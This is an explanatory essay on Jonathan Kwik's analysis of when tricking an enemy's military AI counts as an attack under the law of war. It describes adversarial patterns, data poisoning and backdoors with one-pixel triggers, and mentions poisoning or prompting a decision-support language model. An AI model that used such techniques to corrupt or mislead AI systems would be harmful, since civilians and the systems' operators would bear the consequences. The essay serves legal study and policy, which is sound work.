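# Jonathan Kwik on countermeasures against military AI under the law of war

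## What are anti-AI countermeasures, and why are they hard for the law of war?

Anti-AI countermeasures make an enemy's AI systems err by exploiting weaknesses specific to AI. Armies have long interfered with each other's equipment, using smoke against laser-guided bombs and jammers against radar. Anti-AI countermeasures do the same, but they target the way modern AI systems learn from examples.

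The best-known demonstration comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017). The team, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 3D-printed a turtle with a computed pattern on its surface and photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints. Google's image classifier Inception v3 labelled it "rifle", a label the team had picked at random, in 82 of the photographs. It gave some other wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in 2. It reliably recognised prints without the pattern. A baseball treated the same way was labelled "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs. Earlier patterns of this kind tended to stop working once the camera moved, but these kept working when the angle, distance and light changed. However, the team had full access to the classifier's inner workings.

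*Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik 2024), the main legal study of the subject, opens with the turtle and gives the figure as "around 90%" certainty. This is the classifier's confidence in its answer, not how often the trick worked.

Jonathan Kwik is a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague. He received his doctorate from the University of Amsterdam in 2024 with a dissertation on the lawful use of autonomous weapons. His article on countermeasures appeared the same year in the *International Review of the Red Cross*. The Asser Institute's profile, *Dr Jonathan Kwik*, lists him on the drafting team (2025–2027) of a manual on how international law applies to AI in warfare.

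On the day of his doctoral defence in February 2024, Kwik told the Asser Institute (2024) that AI needed an equivalent of the Tallinn Manual, in which a group of experts set out how existing law applies to cyber operations. Drafting of the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* began eleven months later at the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, under the law professors Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts. On its page for the manual, the institute expects the work to run into 2027. NUS CIL's *AI Manual Workshop* (2026), a report on a meeting that the National University of Singapore held for the project in April 2026, lists publication for 2028. The drafters intend to clarify existing law, not make new law, and until they publish there is no text to check Kwik's positions against.

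### How learning from data creates an opening

In machine learning, developers train a model on examples, such as hundreds of pictures of tanks, instead of writing rules for what a tank looks like. Training adjusts the model until it relies on whatever patterns separate tanks from other things. Kwik traces two weaknesses to this method.

Developers need labelled examples to train a model, but labelled photographs of infantry fighting vehicles are much scarcer than those of dogs. They therefore download open datasets, pay outsiders to do the labelling, or adapt a model that someone else has built. Each of these shortcuts gives a stranger the chance to tamper with the data or the model. Military developers take them too. The Pentagon, for example, has used gig-economy workers to label data for a drone project.

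The other weakness is that a model may rely on regularities no person would notice. People understand why a human lookout makes more mistakes in a blizzard, but a model may work well in a blizzard and then fail because of a bumper sticker.

An adversarial input exploits this second weakness with a pattern, perhaps on a uniform, a road sign or a roof, that makes a finished system misread what it senses. Kwik stresses that the opponent (here, the side using the countermeasure) needs no access to the system, because it only has to put the pattern where the sensors will pick it up. This is true of delivering the pattern, but an opponent who knows the model can design a pattern tailored to it. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, measured how much such knowledge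 helps. They altered digital pictures to fool a simple classifier that was normally right 73% of the time. They cut its accuracy to 8% with complete knowledge of the model, and to 18% with neither its design nor its training data. The missing knowledge made surprisingly little difference, although the researchers warn that results will vary from one model to another.

Poisoning happens earlier, while the system is being trained. Kwik illustrates it with a story about a squad of soldiers sent to seize an insurgent leader. They break into a foyer with a red carpet, rush to the middle without looking around, and are shot dead by bodyguards standing in plain sight. The insurgents had secretly added a rule to the squad's training programme telling soldiers to always run to the centre of a red-carpeted room. Real recruits would have asked their instructor about such an odd rule, but a model is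 shaped by whatever is in its training data. The squad's commander had no warning because no earlier mission had involved a red carpet. Similarly, the side that fields a poisoned system (the deployer) can test it in good faith and find nothing wrong.

Poisoning requires some access, though often to just part of the training data. An opponent may only need to leave tampered material on the internet and wait for a careless developer to collect it.

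A backdoor combines the two techniques. The opponent poisons the system so that it behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, and later presents that trigger. Kwik cites an experiment in which a program for reading handwritten digits identified any digit as an 8 when a single pixel appeared in the corner of the picture. Backdoors are the hardest technique to carry out, because the opponent must reach the system during development and again on the battlefield. They also offer the greatest advantage, because the opponent chooses when the system fails, and one trigger may work on a whole fleet if it runs on the same compromised model.

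### The rules at stake

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, binds both sides regardless of who started the war. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions (AP I), which the United States and Israel have not joined. Its strictest duties apply to "attacks", which Article 49 defines as acts of violence against the enemy, whether in offence or in defence, so soldiers who return fire from a trench are legally attacking just as those who charge it are. Since the rise of cyber operations, lawyers have increasingly read the definition to include acts that are harmless in themselves but have violent effects. A sticker or a corrupted file can count as an attack only under that reading.

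An attacker must respect distinction by directing force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or their property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The attacker must also take precautions by checking that the target is what it seems, choosing means that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the situation changes. Military operations short of an attack carry a looser obligation to take "constant care" to spare civilians, and no duty to weigh expected civilian deaths against the advantage gained. Legal duties therefore depend on whether an act is an attack and on whose attack it is.

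Deceiving the enemy is generally lawful. Camouflage, decoys and false radio traffic are all ruses, and most countermeasures against AI seem to be ruses too. The exception is perfidy, in which one side invites the other to trust in legal protection and intends to betray that trust, for instance by pretending to surrender or by displaying a red cross. AP I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by such means. Whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine is disputed, and Kwik's published position has changed.

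### The problem of partial control

Two cases are easy. If a hacker takes over an enemy drone and fires its missile, the hacker is the attacker and has all of an attacker's legal duties. If a bomb lands in the wrong place because the defenders fed false information to the side that dropped it, that side is still the attacker.

A misleading pattern falls somewhere between the two. Suppose it makes an automatic gun classify a handbag as a rifle and open fire. The opponent never touched or aimed the gun and may have been miles away. The deployer switched it on but may have been unable to see the pattern, since designers often make such patterns imperceptible to people. Both sides influenced what the gun did, but neither fully controlled it. Kwik argues in his 2024 Lieber Institute post, *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare*, that both can then plausibly deny having had enough control to take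 the precautions required of an attacker. If both do, nobody checks the target or weighs the harm to civilians, who are left at greater risk.

Poisoning makes matters worse because a belligerent may corrupt a dataset long before the finished weapon reaches a battlefield, without knowing where or against whom the deployer will use it. It is therefore hard to say in what sense that belligerent controls the eventual shot.

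Kwik sorts countermeasures into five strategies and asks, for each, what harm the opponent intended or could foresee. He takes seriously the simpler view that the deployer is always responsible, since the deployer's weapon fired and perhaps a weapon so easy to fool should not have been used. But he objects that even a careful deployer will often be unable to find the flaw before it shows itself, and so could not fulfil such a duty. Always blaming the opponent would turn smokescreens and other ordinary defensive tricks into attacks whenever a diverted shot hit something.

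### Do these countermeasures work outside the laboratory?

The puzzle matters in practice only if an opponent can do such things in a war, and Kwik thinks they can. In a Lieber Institute post, he imagines an occupying army's sentry guns shooting villagers who carry patterned turtle figurines, and adds that the incident "could take place today".

Kwik's evidence for the trend comes from Ukraine. Ukrainian forces built acoustic sensors to locate low-flying Russian drones, Russia made its drones quieter, and Ukraine adjusted its detection algorithms. Kwik infers from this that the spread of military AI will prompt countermeasures aimed at AI in particular. The inference is reasonable, but the example only supports the claim that countermeasures will follow. It doesn't show that they will target AI in particular, because a quieter drone is also harder for a human sentry to hear and exploits nothing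 specific to machine learning.

Two years earlier, Zhang and colleagues at RAND had reached a much more sceptical conclusion. They printed patterns designed to hide a vehicle from aerial surveillance, fixed them to a Jeep and laid them along its route, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. The test conditions favoured the patterns, since the researchers had full knowledge of the three detection models they were trying to fool. In computer tests, the patterns cut detection almost to zero. Outdoors, they stopped working once the drone climbed above roughly 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve them. The researchers estimated that a pattern would have to be at least as large as a football field to work at the distances from which real surveillance aircraft operate. They added that even a pattern that worked in 99% of video frames would leave the vehicle visible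 about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. They judged attacks of this kind "infeasible in most cases" and noted that cheaper ways of hiding usually exist.

Later research has narrowed, but not closed, the gap between results on a computer and results outdoors. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) put a printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car roof and reduced an aerial detector's confidence that an object was present to between 20% and 34% of normal. But they too had full knowledge of the detector, an older model called YOLOv3, and the arrangement that worked best on the computer, with strips laid around the car, did not work best outdoors.

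A few months later, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, restricted their designs to colours they had measured their own printer producing. They photographed real decals from above and found no detectable effect. But their test could not rule out success rates up to 13.3%, and their simulation had predicted only 12.1%, so the decals may have worked as well as expected.

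Elsewhere, tests described as "physical" may use only small models. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes "real-world tests" on model cars at 1:24 scale. An opponent who can get into the enemy's computers may not use patterns at all. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), ordinary cyber attacks on AI systems are often more practical given that access. If such an attack ends in an outright takeover, the law already handles it well.

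The war in Ukraine now offers a better example than the one Kwik had in 2024. In June 2026, Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks*, for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, that Russian forces were painting military vehicles in vivid stripes to confuse the AI in Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, explained that striped trucks no longer resemble the images the classifier was trained on. He thought the tactic might work better than many people realise, but not for long. RAND's study also suggests that the effect would be brief, since updating a model against a known trick is often trivial. Novak (2026), in *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila*, reported in the Croatian daily *Jutarnji list* that others doubt the stripes achieve much, because human operators still take part in the key decisions. The stripes are cruder than the MIT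 turtle, and painting them doesn't require a copy of the enemy's model. But they do exploit a model's dependence on its training data, and armies are using them, as Kwik predicted.

Hiding a truck, however, is the use that endangers civilians least. A pattern that makes something harmless look like a target is far more dangerous, but there is little evidence that one would work in the field. Zhang and colleagues studied only concealment and left decoys for later work, and the newer tests on vehicles also concern concealment. The main support for Kwik's scenario is still the turtle, whose makers had complete knowledge of the one classifier it fooled. RAND's objection about altitude is much weaker for a sentry gun, which views people from the ground and from much closer. But whoever designs the pattern would still need to know something about the gun's model, and a figurine in someone's hand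 would still have to be clearly visible to the camera. The claim that this "could take place today" therefore goes beyond what anyone has shown, though the field tests do not refute it.

They are even less informative about poisoning, which depends on access to the data rather than on ink, daylight or distance, although a backdoor's trigger must still reach the sensor. According to NUS CIL, Kwik warned at the Singapore workshop that training data could be targeted for manipulation before hostilities begin.

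## When is tricking an enemy's AI an attack?

Using a patterned figurine or a corrupted file to trick an AI can count as an attack only if violent effects are enough, without violent means. The law has come to treat cyber operations this way. According to *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a survey of national positions by CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, lawyers now widely accept that a cyber operation is an attack if one can reasonably expect it to kill or injure people or to damage or destroy objects.

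The Tallinn Manual 2.0, the 2017 edition of the manual on cyber operations, confines the term "attack" to acts whose violent results are foreseeable. If effects alone decided the matter, a belligerent would be the attacker whenever its act happened to end in violence, even by a route nobody could have anticipated. The manual does not require a wish to harm. Knowing that violence will follow is enough, and CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, an analysis of hacked and redirected missiles, gives a practical reason for leaving motive out, which is that a party could otherwise escape the rules by claiming another aim.

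### Partial control and the parry

That standard helps with means that look harmless, but it doesn't settle whose attack it is when two parties influence one weapon. For this, Kwik turns to the Oslo Manual of 2020, another non-binding statement of the law by a group of experts. Its basic rule is that whoever seizes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its use, to the extent of that control and for as long as it lasts.

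The manual's commentary then deals with a hacker who interferes with a weapon without taking it over. Responsibility passes to the hacker if they knowingly or intentionally make the weapon strike a target or category of targets they choose, or if they intend it to strike civilians or fire indiscriminately. If the hacker has no such intention but can foresee that the interference will make the enemy's fire indiscriminate, the commentary mentions only a possible breach of the general duties of care that bind both sides.

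Kwik infers that the deployer remains the attacker in that last situation. If the experts had meant otherwise, he reasons, they would have cited the articles on indiscriminate attacks and proportionality. The wording also allows a narrower reading, since the paragraph on foreseeable harm refers back to the one on intended harm.

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services and a main contributor to the Tallinn Manual, uses the word "parry" for a defender's act that turns violence away from its intended object without choosing a new one. A defender that parries does not become the attacker, because it isn't using the munition as its own weapon, and responsibility stays with the side that fired.

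Boothby cautiously kept to this view in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026). He thinks it may be difficult to call mere deflection an attack. If a defender takes complete control of a missile and uses it against the side that launched it, he sees a strong argument that the defender has become the attacker. Tsvetelina van Benthem's *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021) likewise treats sending a missile back towards the adversary as an attack. Most anti-AI countermeasures fall between mere deflection and complete control. Boothby expects the many cases in that range to remain hard, and hopes that Kwik's further research will clarify them.

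### Kwik's five strategies

Kwik asks what the opponent wants the system to do and what harm the opponent expects. His categories use two machine-learning terms. A system produces a false positive when it mistakes something else for a target, and a false negative when it misses a real target.

An opponent may try to make the system shoot at the deployer's own side, for instance by poisoning it so that it classifies the deployer's tanks as enemy tanks. Kwik calls this a military false positive. In a civilian false positive, the opponent wants civilians hurt, or at least sees an advantage in it. The deployer's weapons then appear to be out of control, which can turn a population against an occupier and force the deployer to withdraw a fleet that otherwise works well. Kwik considers this a powerful option for the weaker side, because a technical team with a printer may be able to neutralise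 weapons worth millions.

Often the opponent only wants the shots to go somewhere else and doesn't care what they hit. This is the agnostic false positive. Each round that a drone swarm fires at a bus or a barrel is one it can't fire at the opponent's advancing column. Kwik's historical example is British deception in the Second World War, when false reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods. Britain presumably wanted only to protect the real military targets, not to have those homes destroyed.

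A false negative makes the system hold its fire, as when a pattern sewn onto uniforms hides infantry from it. In a random drop, the opponent wants the system to make more errors of any kind. Random errors are easier to cause than specific ones, and they may be enough to make the deployer stop trusting the system and switch it off. An opponent can also combine strategies, hiding its own soldiers while making the system attack the deployer's, though Kwik thinks this may require a backdoor.

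For each strategy, Kwik uses categories from criminal law to classify the opponent's possible state of mind towards harming each group. "Purposely" means that the opponent aims to cause harm. "Knowingly" means that the opponent is virtually certain that harm will result, and "recklessly" means that it suspects harm is highly likely. "None" means that none of these applies.

| Strategy | State of mind towards harm to the deployer's personnel or assets | State of mind towards harm to civilians or their property | Is it an attack? |
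|---|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | Purposely | Knowingly, recklessly or none | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | Knowingly, recklessly or none | Purposely | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive | Knowingly, recklessly or none | Knowingly, recklessly or none | If the opponent can reasonably foresee the harm |
| False negative | None | None | No. On an alternative reading, yes, if the damage to the deployer's military operations or capacity is serious enough |
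| Random drop | Recklessly or none | Recklessly or none | If the opponent can reasonably foresee the harm |

Whether the trick is an attack depends on its purpose in the top two rows and on foreseeable harm in the others. Harm to either soldiers or civilians is enough, so a party that tricks the system expecting it to hit someone can't defend itself by saying it didn't know which group the victims would belong to.

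### The market scenario

In his 2024 Lieber Institute post, Kwik applies the table to a hypothetical massacre. A vendor in an occupied town hands out turtle figurines at the Friday market. As the villagers walk home, the occupier's sentry guns, which had never misidentified a villager as a soldier, classify the turtles as rifles and kill dozens of people. Investigators later discover that the occupier's opponent printed the figurines, smuggled them into town and had them distributed on purpose. The outcry forces the occupier to retire the guns.

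The opponent wanted civilians to die, so this is a civilian false positive. Kwik concludes that handing out the turtles was itself an attack, carried out through the occupier's guns, and that it broke the ban on attacking civilians. Kwik notes elsewhere that a failed attack is still an attack if the intent to inflict violence was direct, so the result should be the same even if every villager had put the turtle away in a bag and survived.

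The classification changes if the opponent wants only to draw the guns' fire away from troops it has to move past the town, and would be just as content if the guns shot at trees. The strategy is then an agnostic false positive, and whether it is an attack depends on what the opponent could foresee. Because the opponent gave the turtle figurines to villagers on market day, within range of guns that shoot at people carrying rifles, it almost certainly expected deaths and is still the attacker. If it had instead fixed the figurines to fence posts in an empty field, it would have had no reason to expect injuries, and under the table this would probably not be an attack.

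Kwik disagrees with the Oslo Manual about the altered scenario. As he reads the manual, the deployer is still the attacker if the opponent foresees indiscriminate fire but doesn't intend it. The occupier would then owe the villagers the full set of precautions against a danger it didn't know about, while the opponent who created the danger would owe them much less. Kwik shifts responsibility to the opponent because even the most reasonable deployer will often be unable to detect the trick before the weapon fires. The manual's own general definition of an attack gives him some support, since it includes, as CCDCOE points out, acts that one can reasonably expect to cause death, injury or damage.

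But Kwik's rule is broader than his reason for it. An opponent who can foresee the harm becomes the attacker whether it uses a crude, obvious decoy or an invisible pattern. Whether the deployer could have noticed the trick affects what the deployer must do, but it does not appear in the table.

Kwik's table also does not account for whose civilians are at risk. AP I defines an attack as violence "against the adversary", and CCDCOE takes this to exclude harm that a state directs at people under its own control. In one of its examples, a state hacks an incoming missile and steers it into one of its own neighbourhoods to accuse the enemy of a war crime. CCDCOE finds a violation of human rights law but no attack. The villagers in Kwik's scenario live under enemy occupation, so the exclusion would probably not apply to them. But if the opponent handed out the same turtles in a town it still held,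 to distract enemy drones, it would be an attacker under Kwik's table but not under CCDCOE's reading. This gap is significant because defenders will often be fighting in their own towns.

### How far ahead must the opponent see?

Kwik admits that it is hard to say how certain harm must be to count as foreseeable. In his example, an opponent poisons a system to make it more "aggressive" by inflating the model's confidence that it has found a target. The deployer plans to use the system next month, where and how it chooses. The opponent knows that false positives will rise, but not who will be exposed to them. Kwik thinks this harm is arguably too abstract to be foreseeable, and that nobody can sensibly weigh civilian deaths in a hypothetical future operation. The delay also gives the deployer time to examine the system.

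A backdoor is different because the opponent decides when and where the system will fail. The opponent can see the street when showing the system the trigger, or at least knows which street it is. Kwik therefore considers backdoors the most likely of these techniques to be attacks, and ordinary poisoning less likely.

The passage of time is only a rough guide, however. Delayed harm can still be easy to foresee, for example if an opponent knows that next month's system will guard the gate of a particular hospital. States differ on how long the chain of events between a cyber operation and the harm may be. Denmark, Switzerland and the United States count foreseeable indirect effects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would include the deaths of intensive-care patients after a cyber operation cuts a hospital's electricity. Israel, as quoted by CCDCOE, requires the harm to have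 "adequate causal proximity" to the act, which would make it easier for someone who poisons a dataset to deny being an attacker. Kwik relies on reasonable foreseeability, but CCDCOE says there has been little discussion of what that means in the definition of an attack.

### Smoke over a city

Kwik classes smoke against precision-guided munitions as a random drop. The side that lays the smoke wants the weapon to miss but has little control over whether it lands in a field or a populated area. In his Lieber Institute post, he says that laying a smokescreen is not in itself an attack. The two statements are consistent in open country, because the defenders have no particular reason to expect a stray bomb to hurt anyone.

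Suppose that defenders in a crowded city cover a headquarters in smoke while a laser-guided bomb is on its way. Apartment blocks surround the building, so they can foresee that the bomb may hit someone's home. Kwik's closest example points towards calling this an attack. He imagines a countermeasure that makes a system for protecting convoys from ambushes less accurate in urban areas. The opponent using it can expect, without being certain, that the system will mistake civilians for fighters. The more foreseeable this is, the likelier it is that the opponent must take an attacker's precautions. The same reasoning would make the urban smokescreen an attack. Kwik does not draw this inference from his test himself, and it is hard to reconcile with his remark in the post that most countermeasures remain defensive.

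The British deception raises the same difficulty. Kwik lists it as an agnostic false positive, and the British could surely foresee that the bombs would land on somebody. But he also accepts that when a bomb misses because of enemy misdirection, the attack is still that of the side that dropped it.

Kwik could avoid this problem by limiting his test to tricks that the deployer cannot detect. A crew that sees smoke can hold its fire, so his reason for shifting responsibility does not apply. But he would then have to add detectability to his table. Boothby's parry suggests another answer. Smoke diverts a bomb that is already falling, whereas the turtle figurines in the original market scenario trigger gunfire that would not otherwise have happened. This difference seems to be a large part of why a smokescreen looks defensive and the figurines do not, but Kwik's table does not distinguish diverting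 violence from creating it.

### A blinded air defence

Kwik argues that causing false negatives in an enemy's AI is not an attack, because a system that fails to recognise its targets becomes less violent. He assumes that the system is destructive, and his reasoning is sound for a sentry gun. But an air defence battery protects people by shooting. If an opponent disguises its missiles so that the battery's AI ignores them, civilians may die because the battery did not fire.

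Kwik mentions air defence only in a footnote, where he says that a cyber operation designed to disable it would be an attack on the broad reading, under which serious damage to military capacity is enough. That reading concerns harm to the deployer's forces. Harm to the civilians the battery protects is a separate reason to doubt his "no", although he doesn't discuss it and this argument extends his test. Denmark's position on cyber operations treats disabling a military air traffic control system as an attack if loss of life is a foreseeable result. Even Israel, which insists on physical damage, accepts that cutting the power to a military airfield may be an attack if a crash is the expected result. By the same logic, blinding a battery that shields a city should count as an attack if the opponent can foresee missiles getting through.

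One might reply that each missile strike is itself an attack, so the opponent must weigh the harm to civilians when it fires. This reply works well if the opponent blinds the battery and immediately launches at a chosen target, but less well if the battery stays blind for weeks and an ally fires, because the ally may not know that the civilians below have lost their protection.

The broad reading also has more support than the table suggests by listing it as an alternative. France, Germany, Japan, several other states and the ICRC accept that a cyber operation can be an attack if it disables its target without physical damage. Denmark, Israel and Peru do not. France adds that a temporary or reversible loss of function counts if the enemy has to act to restore the system. If the French position were applied to AI, poisoning that forced the deployer to retrain a model could be an attack, while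 a patch that hid a soldier only as long as it was in view probably would not be.

### Proving what the opponent knew

One objection to the test is that it depends on the opponent's state of mind, which nobody can observe. Boothby concedes that distinctions based on intent will be difficult to establish. Kwik replies that criminal courts have the same problem and infer what people intended from the evidence. Here the evidence is largely technical. For example, a backdoor gives the opponent so much control over the result that the opponent almost certainly wanted what happened. Kwik therefore urges deployers to keep proper records and examine their systems after use, since they are probably the only ones who can find out what went wrong.

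The two versions of the market scenario differ only in the opponent's purpose, so technical traces from the guns could not show which one had occurred. This matters less for Kwik than it would under the Oslo Manual as he reads it, because on his test the opponent is the attacker either way. But a court would still need to know the purpose to decide which rules the opponent had broken. Relying on the deployer's records is also awkward, because the deployer has an interest in blaming the enemy.

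Kwik accepts that evidence will often be missing or classified, and that an opponent can remove a pattern once it has worked. He also replies that he designed the test mainly for people who want to obey the law and need to know, before they act, whether they are about to become attackers. A commander planning to distribute the turtles knows why, and so can use the table in advance without needing proof. But this reply does little to stop a party from exploiting legal uncertainty to deny responsibility, a danger Kwik himself stresses. A clear rule helps against such a party only if someone can establish the facts.

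### Swarms and decision-support systems

Kwik names two emerging uses of AI that make the test hard to apply. One is the decentralised swarm, whose overall behaviour emerges from many drones exchanging messages. An opponent can slip in intruder drones that send false messages. The effects may be chaotic, and in the worst case neither side could predict them. In his Lieber Institute post, Kwik classes this as a random drop but doubts that the table can be used to decide who bears the main responsibility for the harm. On a literal reading, the opponent has not carried out an attack if the result was unforeseeable, which leaves the deployer responsible for something it could not foresee either. Kwik's convoy example suggests that the problem may be smaller than he fears. In that example, the opponent need not know which errors will occur, only that some are likely to hurt civilians. Anyone who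 confuses an armed swarm above a busy city can expect errors of that kind.

The other is the decision-support system, which advises an operator through a chat interface. An opponent can poison the underlying language model to give biased advice, or feed it prompts that draw out a particular answer. The operator then makes the decision, so the trick is not the immediate cause of the harm. Kwik asks whether it was reasonable for the operator to follow the advice, and how far the opponent could foresee that the operator would fall for the trick. He leaves both questions open.

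His earlier article gives conflicting guidance. One of its examples of a military false positive is a trick that leads a remote operator to approve a strike on the deployer's own compound, and the table counts every military false positive as an attack because of its purpose. Yet Kwik also says that if a tank crew obeyed a fake radio order to fire on its own side, we would blame the crew. The enemy has the same purpose in both cases. They differ in how excusable it was for a human to be fooled, which the table doesn't take into account.

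## What must each side do to protect civilians, and from when?

Both sides must protect civilians, whichever is the attacker. Kwik sets out what each must do in either role, and the roles can change between incidents. For example, an occupier's sentry gun may carry out the occupier's attack in the morning and the opponent's attack in the afternoon, after misclassifying a figurine.

| | As the attacker | As the non-attacker |
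|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Respect distinction, avoid indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, and take precautions (AP I, Articles 48, 51 and 57(2)) | Take constant care, and protect civilians from the dangers of military operations, including failures of its own systems (Articles 57(1) and 58) |
| Opponent | The same duties, for whatever the tricked system strikes (Articles 48, 51 and 57(2)) | Respect basic distinction, take constant care and take precautions in defence (Articles 48, 57(1) and 58), but with no duty to assess proportionality |

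An opponent that becomes the attacker must verify targets, assess proportionality and take precautions, even though it doesn't own the weapon. Kwik's example of a precaution is triggering the countermeasure only when few civilians are nearby.

Suppose an opponent has a backdoor that makes the deployer's drones fire on the deployer's own tanks. If the tanks are parked beside an apartment block, the opponent must assess whether the civilian deaths would be excessive, and it should wait for the tanks to leave town if it can. If it uses the backdoor while foreseeing excessive harm, Kwik considers the attack indiscriminate and a possible war crime.

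These duties are easier to perform with a backdoor than with a printed pattern. Whoever holds the backdoor's trigger can watch the street and wait before using it. A pattern on a wall keeps working after the person who put it up has left, when nobody may be there to count passers-by or take it down. AP I also requires attackers to call off an attack that turns out to be disproportionate, so an opponent that can't remove its pattern in time has to be much more careful about putting it up.

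A non-attacking opponent has more freedom than an attacker because it doesn't have to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. But Kwik says that it still may not use a countermeasure when it is "blatantly obvious" that the system will go on a rampage in a crowded street. Suppose an opponent wants to get three supply trucks past armed drones, and hangs patterned banners along a lane to draw their fire. It expects about ten farm workers to die. An attacker would have to give up the plan if ten deaths were too many for the advantage of getting three trucks through. A non-attacker would have to look for an emptier lane. If there was none, no proportionality rule would forbid the plan, but the duty of constant care would still do so if the danger were plain enough.

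This opponent foresees the deaths, so it is the attacker under Kwik's test but not under the Oslo Manual as he reads it. The lack of a duty on non-attackers to assess proportionality therefore matters most under the Manual's rule, which Kwik rejects. Under his own test, an opponent that isn't the attacker will usually have no foreseeable harm to weigh. The blinded air defence battery is an exception. Kwik's table doesn't treat false negatives as attacks, so the opponent would owe the city's residents constant care but wouldn't have to assess proportionality.

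### Why one side's breach does not excuse the other

Under Article 51(8) of AP I, a party must follow the rules protecting civilians even when its enemy breaks them. Kwik compares countermeasures to human shields. A commander whose enemy hides behind civilians can't launch a disproportionate attack and blame the enemy for the excess deaths. Similarly, if the occupier's sentry guns start shooting villagers who carry patterned turtles, the occupier must intervene even though its opponent planned the deaths. The opponent, in turn, can't defend itself by saying the occupier should have bought better guns.

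A deployer that isn't the attacker must therefore still monitor its systems, step in when they endanger civilians, and make them resistant to tricks. However, Kwik limits this responsibility to countermeasures that are "foreseeable and identifiable", because the law demands feasible precautions and a deployer can't guard against a flaw that nobody could find. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) adds a technical reason, which is that an opponent needs to discover only one weakness, while the deployer can block only those it knows about. Failing to know about the weakness that the opponent used is therefore not, on its own, evidence of negligence.

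The limit leads to very different results for two deployers with equally compromised weapons. Suppose one recklessly approved a model built on data from unsafe sources, while the other took every reasonable step to secure its data but a highly skilled opponent still planted a backdoor. Kwik finds it easier to argue that the careless deployer violated its duties of review and constant care. He also says a deployer that releases badly poisoned systems could be responsible for an indiscriminate attack.

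Some deployers fall between these cases because they know the general danger but nothing specific. Every modern army knows that some pattern might fool its guns, but few can say which one. Kwik's requirement that the countermeasure be identifiable protects such a deployer, but it could equally protect one that knows nothing specific because it has avoided looking.

Kwik's 2024 book, *Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies*, has a chapter on "manufactured ignorance", according to a review by Laugrand (2025), *Jonathan Kwik, Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies*. The term covers commanders who could learn more about a weapon's risks, for instance by analysing earlier deployments, but deliberately don't, for operational or practical reasons. The book discusses them as a problem of criminal liability. The same idea is needed here, because the limit on the deployer's duty is fair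 only if a deployer can't benefit from choosing not to learn about the risks.

### What a weapon review can and cannot catch

Article 36 of AP I requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can ask where the training data came from, who labelled it, and whether known tricks fool the system. They are much less likely to find a well-made backdoor, which Kwik accepts even a good-faith review can miss. Commanders are entitled to rely on a favourable review, but must stay alert to signs in the field that something is wrong.

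The timing of reviews adds to the problem. In his 2025 chapter, Kwik notes that states often treat the review as a single check before they adopt a weapon. Others repeat it at each stage of development, and some require a new one when the weapon is modified. But people's understanding of a weapon can change while the weapon stays the same, which Kwik calls an "epistemic transformation". His examples are accidents, but discovering a backdoor fits too. The backdoor has been in the model since training, so finding it doesn't change the weapon and wouldn't trigger a new review under a rule that requires one only after modification.

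A 2023 US Department of Defense directive goes somewhat further by requiring a new review of a variant of an approved autonomous weapon if changes in expected enemy countermeasures put the variant outside the scope of the earlier review. This helps with anticipated countermeasures, but not with an unsuspected backdoor.

Kwik proposes "Iterative Review", in which approval of a weapon is always provisional. Reviewers would keep collecting data after the weapon enters service and could restrict or withdraw their approval at once. He presents this as a recommendation, not as existing law, because it is hard to derive a continuing duty from Article 36, which refers to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon. He also admits that this would be a heavy burden for states with few resources, and many states do not carry out even ordinary reviews.

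### Kwik's advice to commanders

According to Laugrand, Chapter 6 of the 2024 book covers the same three kinds of countermeasure as Kwik's article. In his Lieber Institute post on the turtles, Kwik refers readers to a chapter on how commanders can reduce the risk such tricks pose to their missions.

More broadly, the book advises commanders to consider the enemy when deciding whether to deploy an AI weapon. In *Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies* (2024), a summary on the Lieber Institute's blog Articles of War, Kwik says that control over an autonomous weapon begins long before its release, with study of the technology, the surroundings and the adversary. A commander should also ask whether a weapon without AI would do the job. If the AI weapon is still better, the commander can limit where and when it operates. In an example that Laugrand reports, a system can't tell a tram from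 a tank, so the commander confines it to an area without trams.

Commanders can't test a model themselves, so Kwik wants the state to tell them what conditions it was designed and tested for. He calls these conditions the "intended operational environment", which might be fighting regular forces in thinly built-up suburbs, in daylight and ordinary weather. A commander who stays within that environment can rely on the reviewers' legal assessment. Laugrand reports a stricter corollary, that using a weapon outside the scenarios it was designed for should in itself violate the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

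This works well for snow or darkness, which a commander can foresee, but less well against an opponent that brings the problem into the approved environment. In the market scenario, the occupier may have stayed within every limit its reviewers set and still encountered the figurines.

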